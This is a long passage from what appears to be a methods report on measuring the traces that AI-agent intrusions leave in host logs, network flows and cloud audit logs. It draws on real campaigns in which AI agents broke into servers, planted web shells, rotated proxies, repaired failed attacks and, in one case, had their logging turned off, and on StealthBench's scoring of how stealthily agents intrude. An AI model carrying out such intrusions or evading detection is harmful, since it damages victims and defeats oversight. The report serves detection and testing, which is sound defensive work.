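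Legitimate AI agents can make an intruder's habits less rare. Sophos, a security company, found that ordinary coding agents were setting off a detection rule more than five years old. The rule looked for malicious PowerShell disguised with a particular kind of text formatting, and the agents wrote commands with similar formatting. To get results that apply to a company whose developers use coding agents, testers should include such agents in the baseline runs. Otherwise, the rarity weights of an AI intruder's commands would be too high.

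### How an agent's habits change the counts

An agent often runs many short commands because it reads each result before choosing the next command. Each command may start a new shell as well as the program it names, which doubles the number of process starts compared with a person doing the same work in one open shell.

Errors increase the counts further. Sophos reports that when a command fails, coding agents try other tools and techniques until something works. Its example is OpenAI's Codex trying to download and run a Python installer. *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts* (Trent, 2026) describes a faster case from JadePuffer, a ransomware operation run by an AI agent, in which the agent failed to create an administrator account and had a working fix about 31 seconds later.

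An agent that needs six attempts to do one thing can produce six times as many process starts as an agent that succeeds at once, even though both end with the same access. The tester should therefore report attempts and completed actions separately. Host logs alone often can't show which attempts failed. Programs use exit codes to report errors, but Sysmon doesn't record the exit code when a process ends. Event 4689 in the Windows security log does, but a program can finish normally without doing what the agent wanted. The agent's transcript is usually a better source for counting failed attempts.

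Agents also write scripts to disk. A script adds a file and may replace many separate commands. Suppose an agent checks 30 settings on a Windows machine in three different ways:

| Method | Process starts | Distinct command lines | Files created by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commands, each in a new shell | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| One shell script that runs 30 programs | 31 | 31 | 1 |
| One Python script that reads the settings directly | 1 | 1 | 1 |

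The agent learned the same things each time, but the number of process starts varied by a factor of 60. A low process count is therefore weak evidence that an agent did little. Network connections and file writes still appear in the logs under the Python process, so a tester can look for single processes with unusually many other events. PowerShell can log the text of the scripts it runs as event 4104. For other languages, the tester should keep a copy of each script, because Sysmon's file-creation event normally records only the file's name and time.

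A file count also ignores what the file contains. In September 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a case in which the attacker had an agent leave behind an 80-page report on the weaknesses it had exploited. That report would add one to the file count. Investigators also saw structured text files used to pass information between agents and sessions, and they may learn far more about an operation from such files than from hundreds of process starts.

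### Host traces from real agent-run campaigns

The most detailed public figures on AI agents' host traces come from real attacks. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 24 November 2026) is Unit 42's account of campaigns in which attackers used AI agents to break into systems on several platforms. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports its main findings. Unit 42 tracked more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026, against targets in government, logistics, manufacturing and other sectors. Each began with a web shell, a small program on a web server that runs commands sent over the internet. People chose the goals and provided the first access, and agents then carried out most of the attack.

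In one attack, the agent was active for 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 unique commands. Another campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds while a person was in control and 1.4 seconds once an agent took over.

None of these figures is a count of host events. Commands sent through a web shell usually start a shell under the web server's process, so 800 unique commands probably meant at least 800 process starts. The true number could be much higher because one command can start several processes. Faisal reports that the agents used section headers to organise their shell commands, and an agent may send five checks, each under its own header, as one command. The published figure also leaves out repeats, so it is closer to a count of distinct command lines than of process starts.

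File traces are easier to measure. In one campaign, an agent used stolen credentials to move from a Linux server to a Windows server and began placing web shells there within two minutes. Over the next 26 minutes it put them in more than 40 locations, rotating five variants. Counting new file paths would give more than 40, while counting distinct file contents might give only five. Both counts are useful, because responders have to find every copy but only have to analyse each variant once. The copies would also count as changes that survive a reboot, since files on a web server normally do.

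Other traces came from failed attempts. In one campaign, an agent tried five ways to gain higher privileges, one after another. When ready-made programs failed, it compiled its own on the target. Compiling adds source files, a finished program and several process starts. Compilers are rare on most servers, so weighting traces by rarity would make this activity stand out more than a plain count would. In another case, an agent with access to a cloud account listed 20 services in eight regions, which would appear mainly in the cloud provider's logs.

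The agents also left text that people rarely leave. Faisal reports section headers in every campaign, and scripts with notes on the agent's reasoning in more than half of them. Trent describes similar comments in the JadePuffer scripts, where the agent explained why it was targeting certain databases. A tester can measure the share of recovered scripts with such notes, but needs access to the scripts' contents. Some command habits may also help identify which model an intruder used.

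The figure for headers calls for caution because Unit 42 could only include attacks it had recognised as the work of AI agents, and headers and reasoning notes may have been part of how it recognised them. An agent that wrote plain commands at a slower pace might not appear in the account. The figures are good evidence that some real agents leave many commands and a lot of explanatory text, but they can't establish how common this is among all agent-run intrusions. The reported findings also don't include sign-in counts or a baseline for the affected machines.

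### Session files from an agent on the victim's machine

If an intruder takes over a machine that already has a coding agent installed and uses that agent to carry out the attack, the agent may write its transcript to the victim's disk, as it does for its usual user. The transcript then becomes part of the footprint, and responders could recover the intruder's instructions from it along with the commands that followed.

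Kramer (2026), in *Blacklight*, catalogues the files that four coding agents keep in a user's home folder: Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and the Antigravity command-line tool. These files fall into several groups:

- Session files hold requests to the agent and can include commands, output, file paths and the names of internal machines.
- Indexes and histories list sessions with their times and amount of activity.
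- Settings and rules record the model, the folders the user marked as trusted, and whether the agent needed approval before running commands.
- Credential files can identify the account the agent used, and may contain working access tokens.

A tester can count the sessions the intruder started, the requests in each and the commands it ran, and match those commands to process starts by time. If a command has no matching process start, the logging may have a gap. Process starts that match no command may come from a script the intruder left running.

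The counts depend on correct parsing. Kramer's tool at first overstated the number of messages in Claude Code sessions because it did not distinguish the agent's messages from those typed by a person. File formats and locations also change, so the tester should record the agent's version. On a developer's machine, the intruder's sessions will be stored alongside the owner's. Times, working folders and sign-in sessions can help separate them, but if both people use the same account, an instruction typed by the intruder looks the same as one typed by the owner.

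An intruder may also read existing session files without using the agent, which leaves no new session. These files can describe the owner's projects and the systems the owner can access. Kramer warns that events for changed files do not prove that anyone read them. On Windows, confirming a read requires event 4663 in the security log, and auditing must have been switched on for those files before the intrusion. The standard file events on macOS do not confirm reads either.

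Session files can be missing or incomplete. In a case from July 2026, Unit 42 examined an attacker's exposed server that had both Claude Code and Codex set up. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* reports that Claude Code's records showed ten interactions in three sessions, mostly connection checks. The attacker had turned off conversation logging for Codex, so investigators could not confirm how much it was used. This was the attacker's own server, but records could be missing from a victim's machine for the same reason.

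Records kept outside the machine may supply some of the missing evidence. Unit 42 notes that the attacker's setting did not affect the logs OpenAI keeps for its own safety systems. Kramer adds that OpenAI and Anthropic offer business customers feeds of account and usage events, which defenders can store with their other logs. Those feeds would help only if the intruder used an account the organisation manages.

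### Missing event counts in published tests

No published test of an AI intrusion agent appears to give host event counts for each run. A tester who finds 640 process starts in a run therefore can't tell from published work whether that is high or low for an AI agent.

*StealthBench* (2026), the nearest work on stealth, uses language models to judge whether an agent's transcript contains careless actions, such as exposing credentials or setting off a series of alerts. No agent model completed more than 54 percent of tasks without the judges finding such actions. Because the verdict covers a whole transcript and comes from a model, it can't be converted into a number of processes, files or sign-ins. *StealthBench* leaves for future work whether endpoint detection products would catch the same failures.

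Canale and Soulis ran 12 artificial agents and 9 ordinary workloads five times each on one workstation. They reported which ones their detector found and how long a scan took, but not how many events each produced. Their agents stood in for tools that employees install, so even full event counts would be a poor estimate of how many events an intruder moving between machines would produce.

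## Counting network traffic, scan breadth and pace

An agent that starts few processes can still contact thousands of machines, so testers also count network connections and, if an attack reaches a cloud account, API calls to the provider. Logs of both include timestamps, so testers can also calculate how fast the agent worked. Security companies often mention speed when they attribute an intrusion to an AI, but ordinary scripts are also fast.

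### Measures from network records

| Measure | How to count it | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flow count | Distinct connections, each with its own addresses, ports, protocol and start time | Flow records |
| Bytes in each direction | Bytes the agent's machines send and bytes they receive, as two totals | Flow records |
| Distinct destinations | Different addresses the agent tries to reach | Flow records |
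| Scan breadth | Different pairs of host and port the agent tries to reach | Flow records without sampling |
| Share of failed connections | Attempts that never open, divided by all attempts | Flow records with TCP flags |
| New internal host pairs | Pairs of machines inside the network that exchange traffic in this run but in no baseline run | Flow records from this run and the baseline |
| Connections per second | Connections that start within a stated period, divided by its length | Flow records |
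| Requests per second | Requests sent inside connections within a stated period, divided by its length | Packet capture or the server's own log |

Most of these connections use TCP, a protocol that opens each connection with a short exchange of packets. Flags in the packets mark attempts to open, refuse or close a connection, so the tester can identify a failed attempt from a flow record that includes them. Without flags, the tester has to infer failures from packet counts or use a packet capture. UDP, a simpler protocol, has no opening exchange, so the tester should leave it out of the failed share. If a server accepts a connection and then rejects the password, the connection still counts as successful.

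The flow count is often lower than the number of flow records because many routers write one record for each direction and start a new one whenever a timer runs out. With a five-minute timer, a single file copy that lasts 50 minutes produces 20 records. The tester should join these records before counting.

A tester should report the number of hosts and the number of ports along with the scan breadth. Scanning ten ports on 254 hosts and scanning 254 ports on ten hosts both give 2,540 host-port pairs, but the first agent was looking for particular services across a network and the second was examining a few machines closely.

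A single intrusion can change several of these measures at once. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an intruder at an internet provider who failed to connect directly from the compromised servers to an outside address, then found a neighbouring server with different network access and used it as a relay. The direct attempts would have raised the share of failed connections. The relay would probably have added new internal host pairs, if those servers did not normally exchange traffic. It would also have sent the same data across the network twice, so a tester who added up bytes from every collector would have counted it twice.

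### What encryption hides

All the flow-based measures still work on connections encrypted with TLS (which protects web traffic) or SSH (which protects remote command sessions), because encryption hides a connection's contents but usually leaves the addresses, ports, times and byte counts readable. The opening messages of a TLS connection often also include the server's name, although newer extensions can hide it.

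Requests per second are harder to count. One encrypted connection can carry hundreds of requests, which appear in a packet capture only as bursts of unreadable data. The tester can instead count requests in the server's log or, because the tester controls the range, keep the keys needed to decrypt the capture.

Encrypted tunnels such as VPNs also hide the addresses and ports of the connections inside them. If an agent scans 2,540 address-port pairs through a tunnel, a collector between the tunnel's two ends records a single destination. The tester needs another collector beyond the far end to measure the scan's breadth.

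### Two runs that rank differently

In an invented example, the agent in run A looks for services by sending one 60-byte packet to each of 10 ports on 254 addresses, which makes 2,540 address-port pairs. Only 20 of the addresses belong to working machines, and each of those machines has two of the 10 ports open. The agent in run B has already identified what to copy. It connects to three file servers and copies 500 megabytes.

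| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Flow count | 2,540 | 3 |
| Bytes sent | about 150 kilobytes | about 7 megabytes |
| Bytes received | about 9 kilobytes | 500 megabytes |
| Distinct destinations | 254 | 3 |
| Scan breadth | 2,540 | 3 |
| Share of failed connections | 98.4% | 0% |
| Duration | 50 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Connections per second | 51 | 0.04 |

Run A's scan is almost 850 times broader than run B's, but run B has more than 3,000 times the traffic volume. The short packets that run B sends to confirm receipt total over 40 times as many bytes as run A's entire scan.

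A combined score would hide this disagreement. To add bytes to breadth, the tester has to decide how many bytes a host-port pair is worth. Run A ranks first if a pair is worth more than about 197 kilobytes, and run B ranks first below that. The traffic data provide no basis for choosing that value, so the tester should publish the measures separately.

The collector's settings can also change the ranking, because packet sampling can miss nearly all of a small scan but still give a usable estimate of a large copy's volume. Suppose the router samples one packet in every 1,000. Run A sends 2,540 packets, one per pair, so the router would record two or three of them on average, and there is an 8 percent chance that it would record none. Run B's copy takes about 333,000 full-size packets, and the router would sample about 333 of them, enough to estimate the volume to within about 11 percent in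 19 cases out of 20.

The figures for run A assume that the agent scans a different subnet (a group of addresses that share a local network), so its packets pass through the router. If the agent scanned its own subnet, its computer would first send a request to find the device with each address, and would send the packet that opens a connection only if a device replied. Attempts to reach the 234 unused addresses would then leave no flow records, even with a collector on the local network.

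Subtracting a baseline works better for run A than for run B. If ordinary runs average 60 failed connections and rarely exceed 100, run A's additional 2,500 are easy to find. If ordinary runs move an average of 40 gigabytes with a standard deviation of 2 gigabytes, run B's additional 500 megabytes are only a quarter of a standard deviation, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. The tester would have to trace run B's copy using the agent's process and the start times of its connections.

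### Counting calls to a cloud provider

Network records are a poor way to count calls to a cloud provider, because many calls can share one encrypted connection. The provider's audit log normally has a separate entry for each call it covers. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), the main audit log is CloudTrail. AWS advises investigators to learn which CloudTrail fields matter and how to interpret them.

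Three measures cover most of what a tester needs:

- **Calls per second** is the largest number of calls in any period of a stated length, divided by that length.
- **Distinct source addresses per credential** is the number of different addresses from which the agent uses one key or token.
- **Distinct identities used** is the number of different users, roles and service accounts as which the agent makes calls.

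The tester should count calls per second over a sliding window, because fixed windows split a burst that crosses a boundary into two smaller counts. The tester also has to check how precisely the log records time, since timestamps in whole seconds can't support a rate measured in milliseconds. Some software retries failed calls automatically, which can raise the rate without any decision by the agent.

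The tester should count identities and credentials separately. On AWS, a role issues temporary keys. An agent that uses the same role five times may receive five different keys, which count as five credentials but only one identity. CloudTrail's source-address field can also list an AWS service that made a call on the user's behalf, and the tester should not count that service as another address.

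Attackers can spread their requests across many addresses. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign that the cloud security company Wiz investigated. The operator used ARTEX, an open-source framework for attacks by AI agents, or a similar tool. Almost every request came through a different commercial proxy, and a single target recorded more than 220 addresses. Counting requests per address would show almost no activity from any one source, but counting per credential would group the requests that used the same stolen key. The operator also tried public sign-up pages and open storage, where there may be no credential to count by.

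### Twelve calls from eleven addresses

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. The attacker broke into an internet-facing marimo notebook, a tool for running Python code in a browser, and took two cloud credentials from the machine. The attacker used these to retrieve an SSH key from AWS's store for passwords and keys, then used the key to log in to a bastion, a server that acts as the entrance to an internal network. From there, the attacker copied a database.

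The requests for stored secrets included 12 calls in 22 seconds, an average of only 0.55 per second. They came from 11 addresses belonging to Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code at many locations, and no address made more than two calls. If all the calls used the same key, it was used from 11 addresses in less than half a minute, which would be unusual for most legitimate keys.

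The attacker then opened eight SSH sessions on the bastion from six addresses within 113 seconds. Most network measures would have been small at this stage because all eight connections went to the same service on one machine. Encryption also hid the commands from the network. The bastion had a saved password for the database, so it had probably exchanged traffic with the database server before, and the two would not count as a new pair.

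Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but the timeline in the same article runs for 68 minutes and 39 seconds, including a 48-minute pause between the end of the notebook session and the first AWS call. An average rate over the whole attack would mostly reflect that pause, so a tester should report active periods separately.

Clark accepts that speed, parallel work and many source addresses are also common in sophisticated scripts. The case for an AI agent is that something composed the commands during the attack, and Clark gives four kinds of evidence for this:

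- The attacker copied specific database tables although nothing on the bastion identified the application that used them. The list resembled the tables of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, but included one that Langflow does not have.
- One block of commands began with a comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do."
- The commands had features that help another program read the results, such as separator lines and limits on output length.
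- The attacker took values from earlier output, including the database password, and used them in later commands.

The table names are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the attacker had asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds before copying the first one. If that request worked, the names could have come from the list. This would still suggest that someone or something read the list and chose from it, but a model would not have needed to guess about the application.

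Clark argues that a person could have written the Chinese comment, but not while working from six addresses with less than a second between commands. The same article describes one block of commands every 10 seconds, and the five block times are 8 to 22 seconds apart. A person could send prepared commands at that pace, and a proxy could change the address for each connection. The timing therefore adds little, but the comment is still good evidence because finished scripts rarely contain a note about what to try next.

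The shape of the commands and the reuse of values are more persuasive together than separately. Clark concedes that any one of the formatting features can appear in a well-made human script, and that a script with enough parsing could reuse output. But it would be odd to build a script with all of these features for an unfamiliar target. The evidence makes an AI agent the most likely explanation for the later stages, though it doesn't rule out a person directing the work. Alger (2026), in *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own*, reports that AI drove the entire attack, but Clark claims this only for the actions after the initial break-in.

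### Fifty-six calls in 141 milliseconds

Elastic's *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* describes a much faster burst. Elastic, which sells search and security software, attributes the intrusion to CyberStrikeAI and calls it AI-run. The intruder used eight AWS identities in four accounts over 16 days.

The burst's 56 calls give a rate of 397 per second if the tester divides by the burst's actual length, 56 per second over a one-second period, and 5.6 per second over ten seconds if no other calls fell within that time. A published rate therefore means little without its period. The identity count measures how far the intruder's access spread. Eight identities in 16 days is an average of one every two days, which is slow for an intruder that can make 56 calls in a fraction of a second.

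The average gap between calls in the burst was about 2.6 milliseconds. A language model could not have read each answer and chosen the next call in that time, so a program must have sent the calls from a list or a loop, probably with many in progress at once. An AI agent or a person could have written or started that program, and the burst would look the same in either case.

The connection with CyberStrikeAI is better evidence that AI was involved, but it doesn't show how the work was divided between the AI and a person. CyberStrikeAI is a platform for authorised security testing that criminals also adopted. Its owner, ThreatBook, announced in November 2026 that it would discontinue the tool because of this abuse. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP's Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) lists planning by AI agents among the platform's functions, along with tools that a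 person could use directly to manage web shells and control compromised machines.

Microsoft faced this problem in the intrusion at the internet provider. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) reports the company's finding that the compromised servers had communicated with an address that hosted a CyberStrikeAI control page. As The Hacker News reports, Microsoft concluded that this communication linked the attack to the platform, but that it did not show how the operator and the AI had divided the work. The same server later hosted a modified version of ARTEX under another name, so an investigator who looked a few weeks later would have found a different product.

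Microsoft's other evidence was how the intruder responded to failures. After failed database logins, the intruder changed accounts, service names and routes. When a program for reading network addresses mishandled spacing and multiple entries, the intruder repaired it. The intruder made these changes while other parts of the attack were under way, and had placed web shells on three more servers within 13 minutes. According to ThreatRoundup, Microsoft judged that AI had sped up this cycle of failure and repair, but that the evidence did not establish full autonomy.

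### What pace proves

| Activity | Calls or actions | Time | Average per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberStrikeAI burst (Elastic) | 56 | 0.141 seconds | 397 |
| Automated use of stolen keys (hrbrmstr) | 34 | 1 second | 34 |
| Marimo burst (Clark) | 12 | 22 seconds | 0.55 |
| AI agent on an AWS decoy (Faisal) | 94 | 12.7 minutes | 0.12 |

The second row comes from *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026), by a security researcher who runs decoy servers stocked with fake AWS keys. One group used the stolen keys to make 34 calls in a second, mainly to check whether the keys allowed it to send email and text messages. AWS refused nearly all of the calls. The article attributes this burst to a known campaign and does not suggest that an AI was in control.

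The slowest activity in the table is the one where an AI agent was reportedly in control throughout. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an agent attacking a decoy server run by Amazon took one action every eight seconds on average. The comparison is uneven because this figure covers a whole session, while the other three describe short bursts. An agent can also start a script that runs much faster than the agent itself. Even so, the figures do not support a rule that faster activity is more likely to come from an AI.

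The reaction times of agents and scripts overlap as well. The agent on Amazon's decoy tested the stolen credentials within ten seconds. A different operator in hrbrmstr's study, who ran a single script, also tried stolen keys about ten seconds after taking them. Faisal reports that within 348 milliseconds of reading the tool descriptions, the agent picked out the tool that returned credentials. A fast model might react that quickly, but so could a program that searched for the word "credentials".

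Cloud attackers also used automation and changing IP addresses in cases with no reported AI agent. *Tales from the cloud trenches*, by the monitoring software company Datadog, describes an attacker who listed email settings and users, then created an administrator account, all within 11 seconds. Datadog thought this was probably automated. In another case, from May 2024, Datadog found an attacker using both home-internet proxies and a VPN.

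Legitimate software can work as fast as an AI agent. Elastic's detection rule *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* looks for many information-gathering calls in a short time. According to its documentation, administrators and automated systems may also make such calls, and the rule's alerts are rated low severity. To judge whether an agent's pace is unusual, a tester therefore needs baseline runs that include backup jobs, inventory tools and deployment scripts.

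A high pace can show that nobody typed the commands one by one. A very high pace, as in the 141-millisecond burst, can also rule out a model choosing each call after reading the previous answer. Pace between those limits does not distinguish an AI agent from a script. Better evidence comes from later actions that depend on earlier results in ways a script's author would have struggled to plan for. For example, repairing a broken program within seconds and then using the repaired version is better evidence of an agent than either the speed or the repair alone.

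Recovered text can provide evidence that doesn't depend on timing. In the campaign that McCarthy and Ramati describe, the intruder's tools labelled their own work with words such as "pentest" and numbered their tasks in sequence. These labels help link activity to a framework, but a person running the same framework by hand might leave some of them too. Trent considers comments written by language models an increasingly reliable sign that an autonomous agent ran the operation. That goes too far when the comments are the only evidence, because a person can ask a model for a script and then run it.

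Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* describes an earlier Sysdig case in which the attacker compromised 19 AWS identities and gained administrator access in under ten minutes. Sysdig's researchers pointed to code with Serbian comments, invented account numbers and references to a nonexistent code repository. Invented details like these are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model was choosing the commands during the attack. Sysdig described the operation as AI-assisted.

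In a controlled test, the agent's transcript shows who chose each action. The tester can also run an ordinary script that makes the same calls in the same test range. If the script and the agent produce similar rates, address counts and identity counts, those measures show the size and speed of the activity but not whether an AI produced it.

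## Comparing the footprints of different runs and attackers

Two attackers' event totals can't be compared without knowing how far each attacker got. An agent that fails early leaves few traces, and one that never starts leaves none. In the tests for *StealthBench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at first sent no commands in 50 of 70 runs because a content filter kept blocking the prompt. Those 50 runs would have been the stealthiest in the benchmark if ranked by total events. The published results leave them out and use runs made through a different connection.

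### Dividing the total

A common remedy is to divide the total by the length of the run or by what the agent achieved. In an invented example, two agents attack the same network along a 32-step route. Agent A completes all 32 steps in 10 hours, using 800 commands and reaching 8 hosts. Agent B completes 4 steps and then gets stuck. It runs for 4 hours, uses 400 commands and reaches 2 hosts.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Question it answers |
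|---|---|---|---|
| Events per run | 6,400 | 1,600 | How much did the intrusion add to the logs? |
| Events per action | 8 | 4 | How much does a typical command leave? |
| Events per hour | 640 | 400 | How fast do traces build up? |
| Events per host reached | 800 | 800 | How much can responders expect to find on each machine? |
| Events per completed step | 200 | 400 | How many traces does progress cost? |
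| Events per objective achieved | 6,400 | undefined | How many traces does a whole attack cost? |

B left a smaller footprint than A in total but a larger one per step. B's footprint was also smaller per action, but that is little evidence of skill, because B repeated failing commands that left few events each, which lowered its average. The figure per action also depends on how the agent groups its work, since a script that makes 30 checks counts as one action.

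Events per hour and per host are comparable between runs only when the conditions match. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, adding an AI defender lengthened an attack from 4 hours 11 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes and cut the number of hosts compromised from 11 to 6. If the attacker had left the same number of events both times, its events per hour would have fallen by about two thirds and its events per host would have nearly doubled.

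### Comparing at the same milestone

The per-step figure weights all steps equally, but early steps often include broad searching that later ones don't need. A tester can avoid this problem by counting each agent's events up to a point that both reached. Suppose A had left 2,400 events when it completed step 4, and B had left 1,100. B's other 500 events came from failed attempts at step 5.

| Part of the route | Agent A | Agent B |
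|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of step 4 | 2,400 events | 1,100 events |
| After step 4 | 4,000 events, 28 more steps | 500 events, no more steps |

Over the part of the route that both completed, B left less than half as many events as A, even though B averaged more events per step. A's average was low because its later steps left only about 143 events each, while B's was high partly because it included the failed attempts. B never completed the later steps, so the comparison can't show how many events it would have left on them.

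The milestone should be a fact about the network that the range can check and time automatically, such as the agent holding a working administrator password for a particular server. Agents can reach the same point by different routes, so numbered steps may not match between runs. Some events also arrive late. If a task scheduled before the milestone runs after it, the tester should count the task's events with the action that created it.

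A comparison at a milestone includes only the runs that reach it, and those runs may be unusual. In *StealthBench*, the model Trinity Large Thinking had the best average stealth score among successful runs, 0.843 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.656. But Trinity succeeded in only 47 of its 115 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest share of valid runs that were both successful and stealthy, at 53.8 percent, and Trinity tied for the lowest, at 34.8 percent. Testers who compare agents at a milestone should therefore publish the share of runs that reached it.

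### Repeated runs

An AI agent often takes a different route when it repeats a task, so a single run doesn't reliably show its usual footprint. Counts of log events are also likely to be skewed, with many small values and a few very large ones. In *CAM-LDS*, Landauer, Hotwagner and colleagues (2026) counted the log events from 243 scripted attack steps on a Linux network, excluding events that also occurred when the network was idle. One step, a vulnerability scan of a machine, produced more than 40,000 audit events. Most other kinds of log rarely gained more than 100 events from a step, and 45 steps left no events at all.

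An agent that chooses to run such a scan in one run out of ten can produce counts like these:

4,100, 4,600, 5,200, 5,500, 6,100, 6,700, 7,000, 7,800, 9,000, 64,000

The mean is 12,000 events, higher than nine of the ten counts. The median, 6,400, describes a typical run much better. The tester should still report the run with 64,000 events, because it reflects the agent's real behavior and may be the one defenders notice.

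A confidence interval for the median requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Each independent run has an even chance of falling above or below the true median, which is the median of an unlimited number of runs. The chance that nine or more of ten runs fall on the same side is 22 in 1,024, or about 2 percent. The range from the second-lowest count to the second-highest, 4,600 to 9,000, is therefore a 98 percent confidence interval. A 95 percent interval of this kind requires at least six runs, and with six it stretches from the lowest count to the highest.

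Each run counts as one observation of the agent's footprint, because each command depends on what happened earlier in the run. Ten runs of 800 commands each therefore provide ten observations, not 8,000.

A tester can average events per step across runs in two ways. If one run leaves 6,400 events over 32 steps and another leaves 400 events over one step, the average of the two ratios is 300 events per step, but dividing total events by total steps gives 206. Either can be reasonable, so the tester should state which one it is. A run with no completed steps has no ratio to average, but its events still belong in the second calculation.

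Running some tasks more often than others can distort a comparison even when every figure is a rate. *StealthBench* planned five runs of each of 14 tasks for every model, but provider errors and repeat runs made the numbers uneven. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, had one run of one task and ten runs of each of four others. Each rate uses the model's own number of runs, which the paper argues avoids bias, but this doesn't correct for differences in difficulty between tasks. Every model passed one task in every run, and no model ever passed four others. Claude Opus 4.8 had ten runs on each of the seven tasks where it sometimes succeeded, and five to nine on each of the seven where it never did. Giving every task equal weight lowers its result from 53.8 to 45 percent. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which had five runs on every task, stays at 40 percent, so most of the gap between the two disappears.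 Uneven runs can distort event counts in the same way when some tasks produce more events than others.

### Runs that a budget stops

Most tests limit the agent's time, commands or tokens. When a run reaches its limit, its event count is only a lower bound on the full attack's count. If the limit stopped the runs with 9,000 and 64,000 events in the list above, the median would stay at 6,400, because both counts are already above it and finishing the attack could only have raised them. If the limit had instead stopped the run with 4,100 events, that run's full count could be anywhere above 4,100, and the median for completed attacks would lie between 6,400 and 6,850.

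When many runs stop early, the tester can use the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers often use when patients leave a study before it ends. It treats a stopped run as one that needed more events than were observed. The method assumes the stopped runs would otherwise have continued like the rest. That assumption is doubtful here, because an agent that is stuck and retrying is more likely to run out of budget. The estimate will then probably be too low, and some stopped runs might never have succeeded with any budget.

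*StealthBench* excludes runs that fail because of a crash or network fault in the test equipment, but it counts a run that reaches the 50-turn limit as a valid failed attempt. This rule is sensible, and a footprint test can use it too, provided the testers also publish how many runs they excluded and why.

### Adding different kinds of event

Combining process starts, failed sign-ins and new services into one score requires weights, as does combining bytes with scan breadth. Adding up the events is also a choice of weights, because it counts every event equally.

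Kern and colleagues needed a single score to rank the human teams in StealthCup. They multiplied the number of alerts by a weight that depended on the detection system and the severity, then added the results:

P = Σₖ Σₛ w(k,s) × a(k,s)

P is the penalty, a(k,s) is the number of alerts of severity s from system k, and w(k,s) is their weight. For Wazuh, the weights were 50 for a critical alert, 3 for high, 1 for medium and 0.05 for low. For Suricata, which inspects network traffic, they were 500, 30, 20 and 10. One low-severity Suricata alert therefore added as much to the penalty as 200 from Wazuh, so an attacker with three low-severity Suricata alerts would receive a higher penalty (30) than one with 400 low-severity Wazuh alerts (20).

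The organisers said they chose these weights because the two systems use severity levels differently and because they wanted to make noisy methods such as brute-force scanning a losing strategy. Those are good reasons in a contest, but they don't show that a defender is 200 times as likely to act on one alert as on the other.

Weights can also change how attackers rank when all the events come from one source. *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators* (Holm and Helgeson, 2026) describes a 2022 thesis in which Elgh counted the Sysmon events from four attack tools on a Windows system. Caldera produced the second-highest total. ATTPwn produced more process starts and network events than Caldera but fewer registry changes, library loads and file deletions. A tester who gave enough weight to process starts and network events would rank ATTPwn as the noisier of the two.

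Reporting a separate count for each kind of trace avoids having to weight them against each other. A tester who still needs a single score should set the weights before the runs, explain them, and check whether the ranking stays the same when each weight is halved or doubled.

### Four attack tools over 1,700 hours

Holm and Helgeson, of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, ran their own experiment in November and December 2024 and published the results in January 2026. It is the largest of these comparisons and covers four automated adversary emulators, which are programs that attack a network for training or testing without a person choosing each action.

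Caldera and Infection Monkey choose actions by fixed rules. Deep Exploit and Lore, the agency's own tool, use rules to find possible actions and a trained model to rank them. None of the four is a language-model agent. Holm and Helgeson left out two tools based on language models, PentestGPT and CAI, because both needed a person to guide them.

The target was a network of 56 machines in eight segments, two of them behind internal firewalls. Simulated users opened files and browsed web pages on the office workstations. No antivirus or other defence could block an attack. Wazuh only reported alerts, using data from most of the machines and from a network detection system. The tools could run in parallel on four copies of the network.

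Each tool started from one of four positions:

- a Windows workstation, as a user with administrator rights on every Windows workstation in the domain
- a Windows workstation, as an ordinary user
- a Linux workstation, as the all-powerful root user
- a Linux workstation, as an ordinary user

Before each test, the researchers restored every machine from a snapshot and checked that the network was in its normal state. They then ran the tool for six hours without interruption. They completed 283 tests, a total of 1,698 hours. The table gives the mean for each tool over all tests, with the standard deviation in brackets. The machine where the tool started doesn't count as compromised, and the alert figures include only alerts that Wazuh rated at priority 6 or higher.

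| Measure | Caldera | Deep Exploit | Infection Monkey | Lore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines discovered, of 56 | 15 (16) | 0 (0) | 13 (0) | 56 (0) |
| Machines compromised, of 55 | 4 (7) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 53 (1) |
| High-severity alerts | 8,604 (4,609) | 9,718 (371) | 8,736 (484) | 9,983 (950) |

Lore took over 53 machines, nearly the whole network, usually within about three hours. Deep Exploit took over none, although the researchers had given it the machines' addresses so that it could run. All of its attempts, about 2,000 exploits and 4,000 web probes, failed. Yet Lore's average alert count was less than 3 percent higher than Deep Exploit's, so the alert totals alone could not have shown which tool had succeeded.

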